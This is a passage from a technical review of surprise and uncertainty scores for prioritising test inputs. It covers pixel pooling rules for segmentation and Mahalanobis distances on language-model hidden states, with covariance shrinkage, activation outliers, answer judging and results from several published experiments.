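| Maximum | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| 99th percentile | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Average of the highest 1% | 4.24 | 1.01 |
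| Highest average in any 32-by-32 square | 6.06 | 1.01 |

The plain average barely changes when a pedestrian is present, so an image in which slight haze raised every pixel to 1.1 would rank higher. The maximum rises for the pedestrian but also for a faulty pixel, and with 172,032 pixels per image, even ordinary images are likely to contain a few extreme values. The 99th percentile misses the pedestrian entirely because the pedestrian covers less than 1% of the image. Averaging the highest 1% of pixels, or those in the worst square, detects the pedestrian and is little affected by the faulty pixel.

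Both rules require the tester to choose a size in advance. A one-pixel square gives the maximum, and a square the size of the image gives the plain average. The average of the highest 1% also depends on how much uninteresting background the image contains. If the tester crops away some sky, the top 1% contains fewer pixels and the score can rise, even though the pedestrian hasn't changed.

Another option is to average only the pixels above a fixed threshold, but then the score can fall even when every pixel's uncertainty rises. With a threshold of 0.7, two pixels at 0.9 and 0.65 give a score of 0.9, because only the first one counts. If both rise by 0.1, they both count, and the score falls to 0.875. Guarino and colleagues point out that such a rule can therefore miss a general rise in uncertainty.

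Large objects can distort an average too. According to *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation*, the foreground's share of the scan biases average confidence. This is probably because a large organ or tumour has a longer outline, where the network is usually least certain. The scan can then look risky even if the segmentation is good.

### Scores for each class, and weights for risk

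Separate class scores, as in the Hyundai study, solve the pedestrian problem if the model recognises the pedestrian, because the score for that class is then 10. If the model labels the pedestrian as road, and the real road fills 40% of the image, the road score is only 1.08. Class scores therefore work best for objects the model has found but outlined badly. To catch overlooked objects, the tester also needs a rule that doesn't rely on the predicted classes, such as scoring the image by its worst square.

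To get one score per image, the tester then has to combine the class scores. If $a_c$ is the average score for class *c*, a weighted average is

$$s=\sum_c w_c\,a_c,\qquad \sum_c w_c=1$$

Suppose road scores 1.2, vehicles 2 and pedestrians 5. If the image is 90% road, 9% vehicles and 1% pedestrians, weighting by area gives 1.31, while equal weights give 2.73. A tester who considers errors on pedestrians the most dangerous could choose weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, which give 3.72.

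The tester has to choose the weights by judging harm, because the surprise scores can't determine them. High weights on small classes make the image score noisier, because the average for a small class comes from few pixels. The tester also has to decide how to score a class that is missing from the prediction. Scoring it as zero would make an image look safer just because the model failed to detect the only pedestrian.

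### Pooling rules on segmentation maps

Most experiments on pooling use uncertainty scores rather than surprise scores. *ValUES* (2024) treats pooling as a separate component of an uncertainty method, alongside the network, its prediction method and the score for each pixel. Researchers can therefore change the pooling rule alone.

In ten tests on tissue samples, lung scans, microscopic organisms, crops and street scenes, Guarino and colleagues scored each pixel with Monte Carlo dropout and pooled each image's scores in different ways. They used the pooled scores for two tasks, recognising images from an unfamiliar source and ranking badly segmented images first.

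| Pooling rule | Unfamiliar images | Bad segmentations |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all pixels | Near guessing in 6 of 10 tests | Last on average |
| Class averages, equal weights | Top group | Second group |
| Class averages, weighted by area | Top group | Poor |
| Most uncertain pixels, in proportion to the foreground | Middle | Best |
| Mixture model of several pooled scores | Top group | Second group |

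The best rule for finding bad segmentations adapts to the size of the objects. If the predicted foreground covers 5% of an image, the rule averages the uncertainty of the most uncertain 5% of pixels. Weighting by area did poorly because many errors were in small objects, which get little weight.

The mixture model in the last row combines several pooled values for each image, including measures of whether the uncertainty is clustered or lies along edges. Guarino and colleagues scored images as MLSA does, but fitted the Gaussian mixture to the pooled values of familiar images rather than to activations. Kim and colleagues had suggested using the distribution of surprise scores within an image or class, and a mixture model like this would be one way to do that. The model needs a large and representative set of familiar images.

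The plain average did much better on street scenes. Guarino and colleagues trained a network on video-game images, then tested it on 300 more game images and 300 real Cityscapes photographs. The average was competitive at recognising the real photographs, which raised uncertainty overall. It also did reasonably well at finding bad segmentations, because the network was rarely both confident and wrong. These results don't count against Hyundai's use of averages, but the switch from a game to real streets affects the whole image, so the test doesn't show whether an average would catch one strange object in an otherwise familiar scene.

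The overall ranking is also less certain than the paper's very small p-values suggest. Five of the ten tests had only 25 or 26 familiar images. The researchers calculated the p-values from 500 resamples of each test set, but resampling the same few images doesn't add evidence. When they replaced dropout with a simpler score based on the highest class probability, the plain average rose from twelfth place to seventh at recognising unfamiliar images.

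In *U-SEG*, Smith and Ferrie (2026) studied only driving scenes, from Cityscapes and the simulated data set VIPER. They pooled uncertainty over the whole image and over patches, and reported the best result for each set-up. A tester, who has to choose a pooling rule before seeing the errors, will probably do somewhat worse. No combination of data set and network gave reliable gains over the best score from a single run. When the model also had to separate individual objects, such as two cars side by side, the single run was usually best for finding failures.

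Since the best pooling rule varies so much, a tester should compare several on a small labelled sample. This takes little computation once the pixel scores are stored, because the network doesn't need to run again.

### Pooling distances instead of uncertainty

Factory inspection gives more direct evidence about distances. *AnomalyDINO* (2024) looks for defects by comparing each patch of a product photograph with patches from a few photographs of flawless products. It uses features from DINOv2, a general-purpose image model, and measures each patch's distance to the nearest reference patch. Averaging the highest 1% of these distances worked better than the usual rule, which smooths the distances and takes the maximum.

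With one reference photograph per product, the complete method gave a defective item a higher score than a flawless one 96.6% of the time on the MVTec-AD data set and 87.4% on VisA. Defective pixels make up about 2.7% of all pixels in MVTec-AD but 0.55% in VisA, so the best share of pixel scores to average may differ.

PatchCore, an earlier inspection method introduced in *Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection* (2021), starts with the maximum patch score and adjusts it. It finds the most unusual patch and its nearest reference patch, then raises the score if that reference patch is far from other reference patches, because even the closest match is rare. The researchers found this more robust than the maximum alone.

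Both methods detect unusual products, not a network's mistakes. They suggest ways to pool surprise over pixels, but a tester would still have to check whether the network segments the selected images badly.

The choice of rule also affects which parts of an image people label. *Active Learning with Context Sampling and One-vs-Rest Entropy for Semantic Segmentation* (2024) describes a method that sends annotators small regions instead of whole images. In surgical images, averaging uncertainty over each region selected regions on a tool. Taking the maximum also selected background regions around the tool, because they contained a few uncertain pixels along the tool's edge. The researchers wanted those regions as context for training. In testing, the same rule could waste labels on background that the model segmented correctly.

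### Averaging words before or after scoring

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. The average and the maximum are common ways to combine token uncertainties into one score, according to *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (2025). *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) applies both to robot models that output each movement as a series of tokens. It describes the maximum as a measure of worst-case uncertainty and the average as a smoother estimate.

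*Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test of the two orders in the worked example. It uses Mahalanobis distance to rank answers and summaries from two language models, Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Gemma 2 (9 billion), on eleven data sets. Averaging the token vectors before computing the distance produced rankings that mostly scored close to 0 or below, where 0 is a random ranking and 1 is a perfect one. Computing a distance for each token and then averaging produced better rankings on every data set except SamSum, a collection of dialogues to summarise, where the two orders did about equally well.

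These researchers averaged squared distances, which give extra weight to a few very unusual tokens. Part of the improvement may come from a cleaner reference set rather than from the order of averaging and scoring. For the token-level version, they built the reference set only from answers that met a quality threshold, and that filter improved the token-level results by 0.2 to 0.3 on two of the data sets.

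## What stands in the way with large language models

BiDAF's training questions are public, and Kim and Yoo could look inside every layer. Testers of a large language model often have neither advantage. Developers first train such a model to predict the next token in a vast collection of text, which is called pretraining, and then train it further to follow instructions. The finished model writes free text instead of choosing a class or a span. The selection procedure still applies, but each step is harder:

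| Step | Obstacle | Available remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Build the reference set | Pretraining text is vast and often undisclosed | Use other data, such as past correct answers |
| Record the trace | There are many tokens and layers to choose from, and hosted models may hide activations | Compare choices on a labelled sample, or fall back on the model's output |
| Compute the score | Each trace has thousands of values, and a few can be enormous | Standardise the values and regularise the covariance matrix |
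| Check the score against errors | A question can have many acceptable answers | Use a model as judge, with people checking a sample |
| Label from the top | Familiar questions can get wrong answers and unfamiliar ones right answers | Add evidence about correctness, which requires labels |

The first four obstacles concern access and engineering. The last is a doubt about the method's basic assumption, and it would remain even if the tester had all the training text and every activation.

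### Substitutes for the training data

Vazhentsev and colleagues point out that the pretraining data of general-purpose models is extremely large and usually not public. Even if it were public, its size would be a serious problem. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) mentions a fairly small model, with 1.4 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens. At 4,096 values per token and two bytes per value, one layer's traces for a trillion tokens would fill about 8 petabytes. MDSA needs only the mean and covariance of the traces, but computing them would still require running all the text through the model.

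Later training also changes the activations, so traces from the pretrained model can't replace those from the final model. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) counts how many directions account for half of the variance in a layer's activations. After instruction training, the number for the last layer rises from 41 to 111 in OLMo-2-7B but hardly changes in Llama-3.1-8B, going from 35 to 31. Testers can't assume that their model changed as little as Llama did, so they should compute the reference traces with the exact version under test.

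The choice of substitute determines what a high surprise score means:

| Reference set | A high score means the input is unlike | Likely false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning data | The examples used to adapt the model | Subjects the model learned well in pretraining |
| A sample of public text | General writing | Ordinary answers in an unusual format, such as code |
| Past correct answers | What the model has already got right | Correct answers of a new kind |

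Past correct answers are the best fit because the tester wants to find errors, not unusual text. Vazhentsev and colleagues chose them partly because a model may do badly on some of its own training data. On five of their eleven data sets, they kept only answers that exactly matched a reference. On the other six, they used AlignScore, a trained model that estimates how well one text supports another, and kept answers scoring above 0.3. On a collection of medical questions, a threshold of 0.3 worked better than 0.1, which let in wrong answers, or 0.8, which excluded correct ones.

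They also tried correcting for text that is unusual in general. For a hidden state *h*, the relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts the squared distance to a background set from the squared distance to the reference set:

$$D_{\text{rel}}(h)=D^2_{\text{ref}}(h)-D^2_{\text{background}}(h)$$

Suppose two tokens both have a squared distance of 50 from past correct answers. If the first has a squared distance of 48 from the background, its relative score is 50 − 48 = 2. If the second has a squared distance of 20 from the background, its score is 50 − 20 = 30, and it looks more suspicious because it resembles general text but not the correct answers. The background consists of tokens that the model generated in response to C4, a public collection of web text.

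Using past correct answers requires someone to judge which answers are correct, so the method no longer works from unlabelled data alone. It may not need many judged answers, though. The full version of Vazhentsev and colleagues' method, which also learns from answer quality, did nearly as well with 200–500 examples as with 2,000–5,000 on most data sets.

### Prompt or answer, token and layer

A tester can take the trace from the prompt or from the answer. The prompt's trace is available before the model writes anything, so the tester can rank questions without generating answers. But it gives a question the same score whether the answer is right or wrong. An answer's trace can reflect the particular mistake, but if the model picks its words with some randomness, the same question can produce answers with different scores.

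Testers can also compute traces for stored answers by feeding the prompt and answer back through the model that generated the answer. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) did this in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* with answers that people had already checked for unsupported statements. Those human labels would not have applied to newly generated answers.

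The next choice is which token to use. In most current language models, a hidden state can depend only on its own token and earlier ones, so only the last token's hidden state can reflect the whole prompt. Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, compared tokens and layers for recognising harmful prompts. Their method learns from labelled prompts, so it isn't a surprise score, but it requires the same choices of token and layer. The table shows F1 scores, out of 100, for two models.

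| Choice | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| First token, all layers | 80.6 | 79.3 |
| Average of all tokens, all layers | 84.1 | 83.7 |
| Last token, all layers | 86.3 | 86.3 |
| Last token, early third of the layers | 80.4 | 79.9 |
| Last token, middle third | 84.2 | 84.7 |
| Last token, late third | 84.9 | 83.8 |
| Last token, best single layer | 85.5 | 85.0 |

The last token did best on both models, but the late layers beat the middle ones only on Llama. The last token of a prompt may also be a poor guide to errors in a long answer, such as one wrong date in the middle of a paragraph. For distances computed on each answer token, Vazhentsev and colleagues usually got the best results from middle layers. These results give no general rule for choosing a layer, and Kim and colleagues found none for image classifiers either. Using several layers together avoids this choice, and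 in the table it beat even the best single layer, which a tester could identify only with labels.

None of this is possible if the model runs on a company's servers and the tester receives only text. Agnimo and colleagues sort 46 uncertainty scores by the access they need. Distance scores require the model's hidden states. Other scores need only the probabilities of the generated tokens, and some need only several answers to the same question, which they compare for agreement in meaning. In Vazhentsev and colleagues' tests, methods that sampled five answers took 315–700% more time than running the model alone, while their two best distance-based methods added 5–8%.

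Another workaround is to run the hosted model's questions and answers through an open model and use the open model's activations. Zhang, Gong and Choi's results with a general-purpose BERT suggest that this can preserve useful information about how difficult a question is. But the score would measure how unusual the text is for the open model, which may have been trained on quite different data.

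### Covariance in 4,096 dimensions

MDSA needs the variance of every value in the trace and the covariance of every pair. Llama-3.1-8B has hidden states of 4,096 values, so the number of distinct entries in the matrix is

$$\frac{4096\times 4097}{2}=8{,}390{,}656$$

They are harder to estimate than to store. Once the tester subtracts the mean, *n* traces can vary in at most *n* − 1 directions. With 4,096 traces or fewer, at least one direction has a measured variance of zero, so the matrix has no inverse. A hundred answers of 50 tokens each would provide 5,000 traces, which is nominally enough, but tokens from the same answer have related hidden states, so these traces contain much less information than 5,000 independent ones.

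Even 5,000 independent traces would give a poor estimate. Suppose the 4,096 values are independent and normally distributed, each with a true variance of 1. Random matrix theory predicts that the measured variances, along the matrix's own axes, will range from about 0.009 to 3.6. A deviation of 1 should count as 1 in every direction, but MDSA would count it as

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{0.009}}\approx 10.5\qquad\text{or}\qquad\frac{1}{\sqrt{3.6}}\approx 0.5$$

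With 50,000 traces, the two extremes would be 1.4 and 0.8. More data therefore helps, but the error depends on the number of traces per dimension. *Dependency-Aware Shrinkage Priors for High Dimensional Regression* (2025) notes that the ordinary estimate does not converge to the true covariance if the number of dimensions grows in proportion to the number of samples.

The standard remedy is shrinkage, which mixes the measured covariance matrix *S* with a much simpler one:

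$$S_{\text{shrunk}}=(1-a)\,S+a\,m\,I$$

Here *m* is the average of the measured variances, *I* is the identity matrix, and *a* is a number between 0 and 1. Shrinkage pulls every variance towards the average. In the example, the average is about 1, so with *a* = 0.2 the smallest variance rises from 0.009 to about 0.21 and the largest falls from 3.6 to about 3.1. A deviation of 1 now counts as 2.2 instead of 10.5 where the variance is smallest, and as 0.6 instead of 0.5 where it is largest. The Ledoit–Wolf method calculates *a* from the data, and the resulting matrix always has an inverse, even with far fewer traces than dimensions.

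Mohammad and Bayazıt measured how much this matters on Llama-3.1-8B. Their method uses an inverse covariance matrix to find the direction that best separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. The table gives F1 for four ways of computing the inverse.

| Treatment of the covariance matrix | All training data | 100 prompts per class |
|---|---|---|
| Plain inverse | 61.3 | 52.1 |
| Variances only, ignoring covariances | 85.2 | 78.3 |
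| Small fixed amount added to every variance | 86.0 | 81.7 |
| Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage | 86.3 | 79.6 |

Any regularisation was far better than none, and the choice between methods made little difference when data was plentiful. With 100 prompts per class, the fixed amount of regularisation did best, although the paper's text recommends Ledoit–Wolf for small samples. Ignoring all 8,386,560 covariances made results only about one point worse with the full data. A tester with few reference answers could reasonably start with that simple version.

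### Fewer dimensions, but which ones?

A tester could instead shorten the traces with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the traces vary most and keeps only those. The number of directions left differs greatly between models. The table uses figures from *Model Internal Sleuthing*, which measured hidden states for English words.

| Model | Values per hidden state | Directions holding 90% of variance, middle layer | Last layer |
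|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 2,051 | 1,119 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 4,096 | 2,279 | 1,550 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2,304 | 794 | 611 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 1 | 1,925 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 1,536 | 1 | 452 |

Keeping 90% of the variance only halves the length of a middle-layer trace for Llama-3.1-8B. For Pythia-6.9B, it would keep a single number and probably discard nearly everything useful. High variance doesn't make a direction informative. One direction dominates the middle layer of Qwen-2.5-1.5B, yet classifiers trained on the model's hidden states recognised past-tense words with 94% accuracy, averaged over all layers.

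Principal component analysis also relies on the covariance matrix, so it has the same estimation problem. *Principal Component Analysis When n < p* (2025) warns that the method can give misleading results when there are fewer samples than dimensions.

The best directions also depend on what the tester wants to find. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) used Mahalanobis distance to recognise unfamiliar pictures with four image classifiers. Keeping only the most relevant directions improved detection by more than 10 percentage points on average, but they needed examples of the unfamiliar pictures to choose those directions. On one classifier, the best directions for one collection made detection worse on two others. A tester looking for unknown kinds of error has no examples to guide this choice, although past errors may help to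 find more of the same kind.

### Values thousands of times larger than the rest

Pythia's single dominant direction probably comes from massive activations, a known feature of these networks. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* describes these as a few values in the hidden states that are hundreds or thousands of times larger than usual, occur at a single token position and hardly change from one input to another. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) finds such values mainly at the start of the text and at tokens with little meaning, such as full stops. They appear in early layers, persist through the middle layers and fade towards the final ones.

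The last layers have a different kind of outlier dimension, which takes extreme values for most inputs. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) traces these dimensions to the model's tendency to predict common words. A distance that depends heavily on them may therefore partly measure how common the next word is.

Euclidean distance, which DSA uses, is especially vulnerable to being dominated by a few values. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) found that between one and five values dominated both Euclidean distance and cosine similarity in the later layers of GPT-2, BERT and two similar models. In the last layer of XLNet, one of the four models, a single value averaged 180 while the others averaged about zero. The values that dominated similarity were not the ones that most affected the model's predictions. Standardising each value largely solved the problem.

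MDSA already rescales by the usual spread, but outliers can distort that spread. Take a value that is 1,000 at the first token of each text and varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 1 elsewhere. If first tokens make up 1% of the reference traces, the overall variance is

$$1+0.01\times 0.99\times 1000^2=9901$$

The standard deviation is then about 99.5. A shift of 10 would be extraordinary at any other token, but MDSA would score it as only 0.1. Leaving first tokens out of the reference set restores the standard deviation to 1. Full stops may also need to be left out, or given their own reference set.

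Outliers also interfere with shrinkage, because they inflate the average variance *m*. *Compression Hacking* (2025) derives this bias for the Ledoit–Wolf method. If one of 4,096 directions has a variance of a million and the rest are around 1, the average is about 245. With *a* = 0.1, shrinkage then turns a variance of 1 into 25.4 and a variance of 0.1 into 24.6, so two directions that should count very differently count almost the same. If the large variance belongs to a single value, standardising before shrinking prevents this.

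### Many right answers

Before trusting a surprise score, the tester needs to check it on answers known to be right or wrong. With SQuAD, a program can label the model's answers by comparing them with the reference, but this works badly for free text. Yao and Barbosa (2024), in *Accurate and Nuanced Open-QA Evaluation Through Textual Entailment*, give the example of a question about where the television series *The Curse of Oak Island* is filmed, for which the only reference answer is "Oak Island". Exact matching rejects "Nova Scotia, Canada", which is true but less specific, and a longer answer that names the island and gives its location.

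Yao and Barbosa compared automatic judges with human ones on GPT-4's answers to real search queries. Word matching agreed with the human verdict 82.5% of the time and GPT-3.5 80.9%, while a second person agreed 96.6% of the time. Their method, which reached 90.1%, accepts an answer if GPT-3.5 judges that it follows from the reference or that the reference follows from it. This can be too generous, since it allows the answer "in North America" when the reference is "Oak Island". Newer judges are probably better than GPT-3.5, but a tester still needs to know how often they are wrong.

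Errors in judging answers can make a useful surprise score look weaker than it is. Suppose 20% of answers are wrong, and the score ranks a wrong answer above a right one 80% of the time. If the judge mislabels a random 15% of answers, it will mark 29% as wrong, and about four in ten of those will actually be right. Measured against these labels, the same score would appear to rank a wrong answer above a right one only 66% of the time. The tester can estimate the judge's error rate by having people check a random sample of its verdicts.

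However, the judge's mistakes may not be random. Vazhentsev and colleagues used AlignScore both to choose reference answers and, on many data sets, to measure how well the distance worked. If AlignScore gives higher scores to a certain style, the reference set will contain more of that style, and the distance will score better for detecting it. Using a different judge for the final check would reduce this risk.

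Agnimo and colleagues tested the effect of changing the judge. On long answers, a Qwen model marked fewer answers as unsupported than a Llama model did, but both ranked the answers similarly by quality, so the comparison between uncertainty scores stayed much the same. However, a tester who wants the failure rate of the model being tested would get a different figure from each judge.

What counts as an error also varies. In one of Agnimo and colleagues' data sets, a true statement is an error if the supplied document doesn't support it. In another, the model should decline to answer because the question is about something that doesn't exist. A single verdict is crude for long answers, so the researchers split each answer into separate claims and checked each against Wikipedia.

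Answer length can also distort the results. In the data set based on supplied documents, 27% of Llama-2-13B's shortest answers contained an unsupported statement, compared with 85% of its longest. Any score that rises with length would therefore seem to detect errors, even if it were unrelated to the content. Comparing answers of similar length guards against this.

### Familiar but wrong, unfamiliar but right

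Kim and Yoo start from the assumption that models handle familiar inputs better. Even if this is true on average, testing only unfamiliar inputs can miss most errors. Suppose a model answers 900 familiar questions and 100 unfamiliar ones, and gets 10% of the familiar ones and 40% of the unfamiliar ones wrong. A perfect detector of unfamiliar questions would find 40 errors in 100 labels, about three times as many as random picking. But it would miss the 90 errors among the familiar questions, which are more than two thirds of the total.

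A model can answer a familiar question wrongly because its training text is wrong or out of date. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) cites the common belief that Edison invented the light bulb, and facts that have changed since the model learned them. A model that repeats such a claim is reproducing its training data, so there is little reason to expect unusual activations.

A model can also replace an obscure fact with a well-known one. In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) asked six models about film directors, singers and the birthplaces of basketball players. They measured popularity by counting the Wikipedia language editions that cover a person, place or work, because they had no access to the training data. In roughly 40–70% of ChatGPT's wrong answers, the name it gave was more popular than the correct one.

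The effect was strongest for basketball players, where cities given as wrong answers had a median popularity of 186, compared with 75 for the true birthplaces. For films the pattern was reversed, with a median of 5 for the wrong director and 21 for the right one. The popularity of the question's subject differed only slightly between right and wrong answers, with medians of 22 and 18 for films and 9 and 7 for players. If a surprise score mainly reflected how well known the subject is, it would separate right from wrong answers poorly. Ni and colleagues didn't measure activations, though, so hidden states might still reveal some of the errors.

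Some errors don't come from missing knowledge. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) showed that models can give a wrong answer with high certainty even when a separate test indicates that they have the correct knowledge. *HACK* (2025) classifies wrong answers by the model's certainty and by whether it has the knowledge, since a model that lacks a fact needs a different remedy from one that has it and fails to use it. More reference data would help a tester notice that a subject is unfamiliar to the model, but wouldn't reveal when the model fails to use a fact it has.

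Agnimo and colleagues suggest another reason why distances may miss errors in generated text. The same model builds both right and wrong answers from words to which it assigns high probability, so the hidden states for a wrong answer needn't look unusual.

There is less direct evidence about unfamiliar questions that models answer correctly. The BERT model that Kamath and colleagues tested answered many of them correctly, but it is much older and smaller than current models. A change in the input can move a model's activations without changing its prediction, if the output hardly depends on the values that moved. *On the Importance of Feature Separability in Predicting Out-Of-Distribution Error* (2023) makes this point for image classifiers. Across 14 types of image damage, the classifiers had very different accuracies on sets of images at similar distances from the training data. The same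 should apply to current language models, since they answer many questions that nobody has asked in the same words before, but it is not known how often.

The most direct remedy is to include information about correctness in the score. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) measures two Mahalanobis distances for each token, one to past correct answers and one to past incorrect ones, and combines them with the model's own confidence. Suppose two tokens are both 3 units from the correct answers, but one is 1 unit from the incorrect answers and the other is 6. MDSA with a reference set of correct answers would give both the same score, although the first is much more likely to belong to an error. The method, tried on the small model Gemma-3-4B, also shortens the traces, using 252 features per token for a model with 32 layers. It needs a labelled set of both right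 and wrong answers, and if the model is right 95% of the time, collecting 200 wrong ones at random takes about 4,000 labels.

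## Experiments with hidden-state distances in language models

A surprise score is meant to reduce labelling, so it matters how many judged answers a method needs before it can rank test inputs. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) describes several methods that use hidden states. Mahalanobis distance needs judged answers only if the tester filters the reference set for correctness. EigenScore measures how much the hidden states vary when the model answers the same question several times, which takes computing time but no labels. SAPLMA trains a small classifier to recognise errors from hidden states, so it needs a set of judged answers first.

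### Summaries and translations

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) tested Mahalanobis distance on two models whose training data they knew. One was PEGASUS, fine-tuned to write short summaries of BBC news articles, and the other translated from English to French.

They averaged the last layer's hidden states over all the input tokens, and separately over all the output tokens. For summarization, they built the reference set from 10,000 training articles and their human-written summaries, and for translation, from 100,000 sentence pairs. They also computed the relative distance, which is the distance to the reference set minus the distance to general web text. They mainly compared these distances with perplexity, which is high when the model gives its own output a low probability per token.

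The distance was a very good indicator of unfamiliar material. The table shows the chance that a text from another source scores higher than a BBC article, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Score for the summary | CNN and Daily Mail | 38 news publishers | Reddit stories | Chat dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
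| Relative distance | 0.96 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Perplexity was slightly worse than guessing on CNN and Daily Mail articles. A warning would have been useful there, because a common failure was to summarise a CNN article as "All images are copyrighted".

Ranking outputs by quality was much harder. People rated 100 summaries from each of four sources from 1 to 5, and an automatic measure scored the translations. The next table gives Kendall's rank correlation between each score and quality, with the sign set so that higher is better.

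| Score | Summaries, BBC only | Summaries, all sources | Translations, familiar only | Translations, all sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.300 | 0.309 | 0.286 |
| Relative distance, input | 0.015 | 0.336 | 0.147 | 0.195 |
| Relative distance, output | 0.053 | 0.385 | 0.086 | 0.170 |
| Perplexity and output distance | 0.250 | 0.415 | 0.323 | 0.356 |

Among BBC summaries, the distance barely correlated with quality (0.053), and with only 100 summaries, a correlation that small could easily be due to chance. The distance outperformed perplexity only when the researchers mixed the four sources, which suggests that it mostly separated sources with good summaries from sources with bad ones. The medical scans from different hospitals showed the same effect. For translation, perplexity was the better single score even on the mixture.

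Combining hidden-state distance with perplexity helped on both mixtures but made little difference on familiar material. A tester could therefore use both measures when inputs come from many sources, though perplexity alone would do about as well for inputs from a single familiar source. The main comparison did not include agreement among sampled answers or a classifier trained on errors.

### Distances that rank answers backwards

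Agnimo and colleagues included Mahalanobis distance among the 46 scores they tested on Mistral-7B and two Llama-2 models. They averaged the hidden states over each answer and fitted the reference distribution to 1,000 training examples from the same task. The table gives the chance that a wrong answer scores higher than a right one, averaged over the three models. Semantic entropy, a measure of agreement, groups ten sampled answers by meaning and is high when they fall into many groups.

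| Score | Answers from supplied documents | Short factual answers | Long factual answers | Questions about invented things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Relative distance | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Distance in fewer dimensions | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Improbability of the answer | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
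| Number of tokens | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.70 |

All three distances did worse than both answer probability and semantic entropy on every task. Mahalanobis distance was among the five worst scores in 10 of the 12 task-model combinations. Agnimo and colleagues did not test a classifier trained on hidden states.

A value of 0.27 is much worse than guessing. Wrong answers usually looked more familiar than right ones, so a tester working from the top of this ranking would find fewer errors than by labelling at random. Agnimo and colleagues suggest that wrong answers needn't look unusual, but that would explain a value near 0.5, not 0.27.

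The reference set may be the cause. The models got between 57% and 96% of the test answers wrong across the 12 combinations. If their error rates on the training examples were similar, and nobody removed the wrong answers, the reference set consisted mainly of errors. A low distance would then mean that an answer resembled a typical error.

Answer length could have the same effect. Long answers tend to have averaged traces closer to the mean, and in the task with supplied documents they were also the most likely to contain an error. The distance was furthest below 0.5 on the two tasks where length best predicted errors, which fits this explanation.

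The reference set was also too small to give an invertible covariance matrix, so the plain distance depends heavily on how the software handles this. The version with fewer dimensions largely avoids the problem but did little better, so the shortage of data is probably not the main cause.

The shortage may explain another odd result. Agnimo and colleagues combined the distance with perplexity by converting each to a percentile of the training values and averaging the two. On all four tasks, the combination scored the same as perplexity alone to two decimal places. If nearly every new answer lay further out than the training answers, they would all be at about the 100th percentile for distance, and averaging would leave them ranked by perplexity.

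### Learning from distances at every layer

Vazhentsev and colleagues avoided some of these problems by scoring each token separately and building the reference set from correct answers. Their full method also learns how to weight the layers:

1. Collect answers from the model, judge them, and divide them into two parts.
2. From the first part, keep the hidden states of the correct answers as a reference set for each layer.
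3. For each answer in the second part, compute the average token distance at every layer.
4. Reduce these distances to ten numbers by principal component analysis, and fit a linear regression that predicts the answer's quality from them.
5. Rebuild the reference sets from all the judged answers.

The learned distances are relative, and one version gives the regression the probability of the whole answer as an extra input. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, scored so that a random ranking gets 0 and a perfect one gets 1. TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, CoQA and SciQ test reading comprehension, TriviaQA contains trivia questions, GSM8k contains school mathematics problems, and MMLU is multiple choice.

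| Score | Learns from judged answers | TruthfulQA | CoQA | SciQ | TriviaQA | GSM8k | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | No | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Semantic entropy, 5 answers | No | 0.17 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| SAPLMA | Yes | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Learned distances | Yes | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
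| Learned distances and probability | Yes | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.82 |

Learned distances did better than the trained classifier, SAPLMA, on five of these six data sets. But they did worse than plain answer probability on four, even though probability needs no judged answers. With probability added, the regression gave the best results in the table on four data sets, by a wide margin on MMLU. On the other two, CoQA and SciQ, probability alone did better.

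Averaging the hidden states before computing the distance needs no judged answers, but it gave a useful ranking only on GSM8k, where it didn't beat answer probability.

The judged answers also need to come from the task being tested. When the researchers trained on 400 examples from each of the other data sets, the combined score on TruthfulQA fell from 0.35 to 0.12, well below the score for probability. On MMLU it fell only from 0.82 to 0.68, still far above probability. SAPLMA dropped to about 0.01 on TruthfulQA and 0.09 on SciQ. A second way of combining distance with probability held up better, scoring 0.28 on TruthfulQA and 0.77 on MMLU. A tester who wants to reuse old labels on a new task should therefore check the ranking against a few labels from that task.

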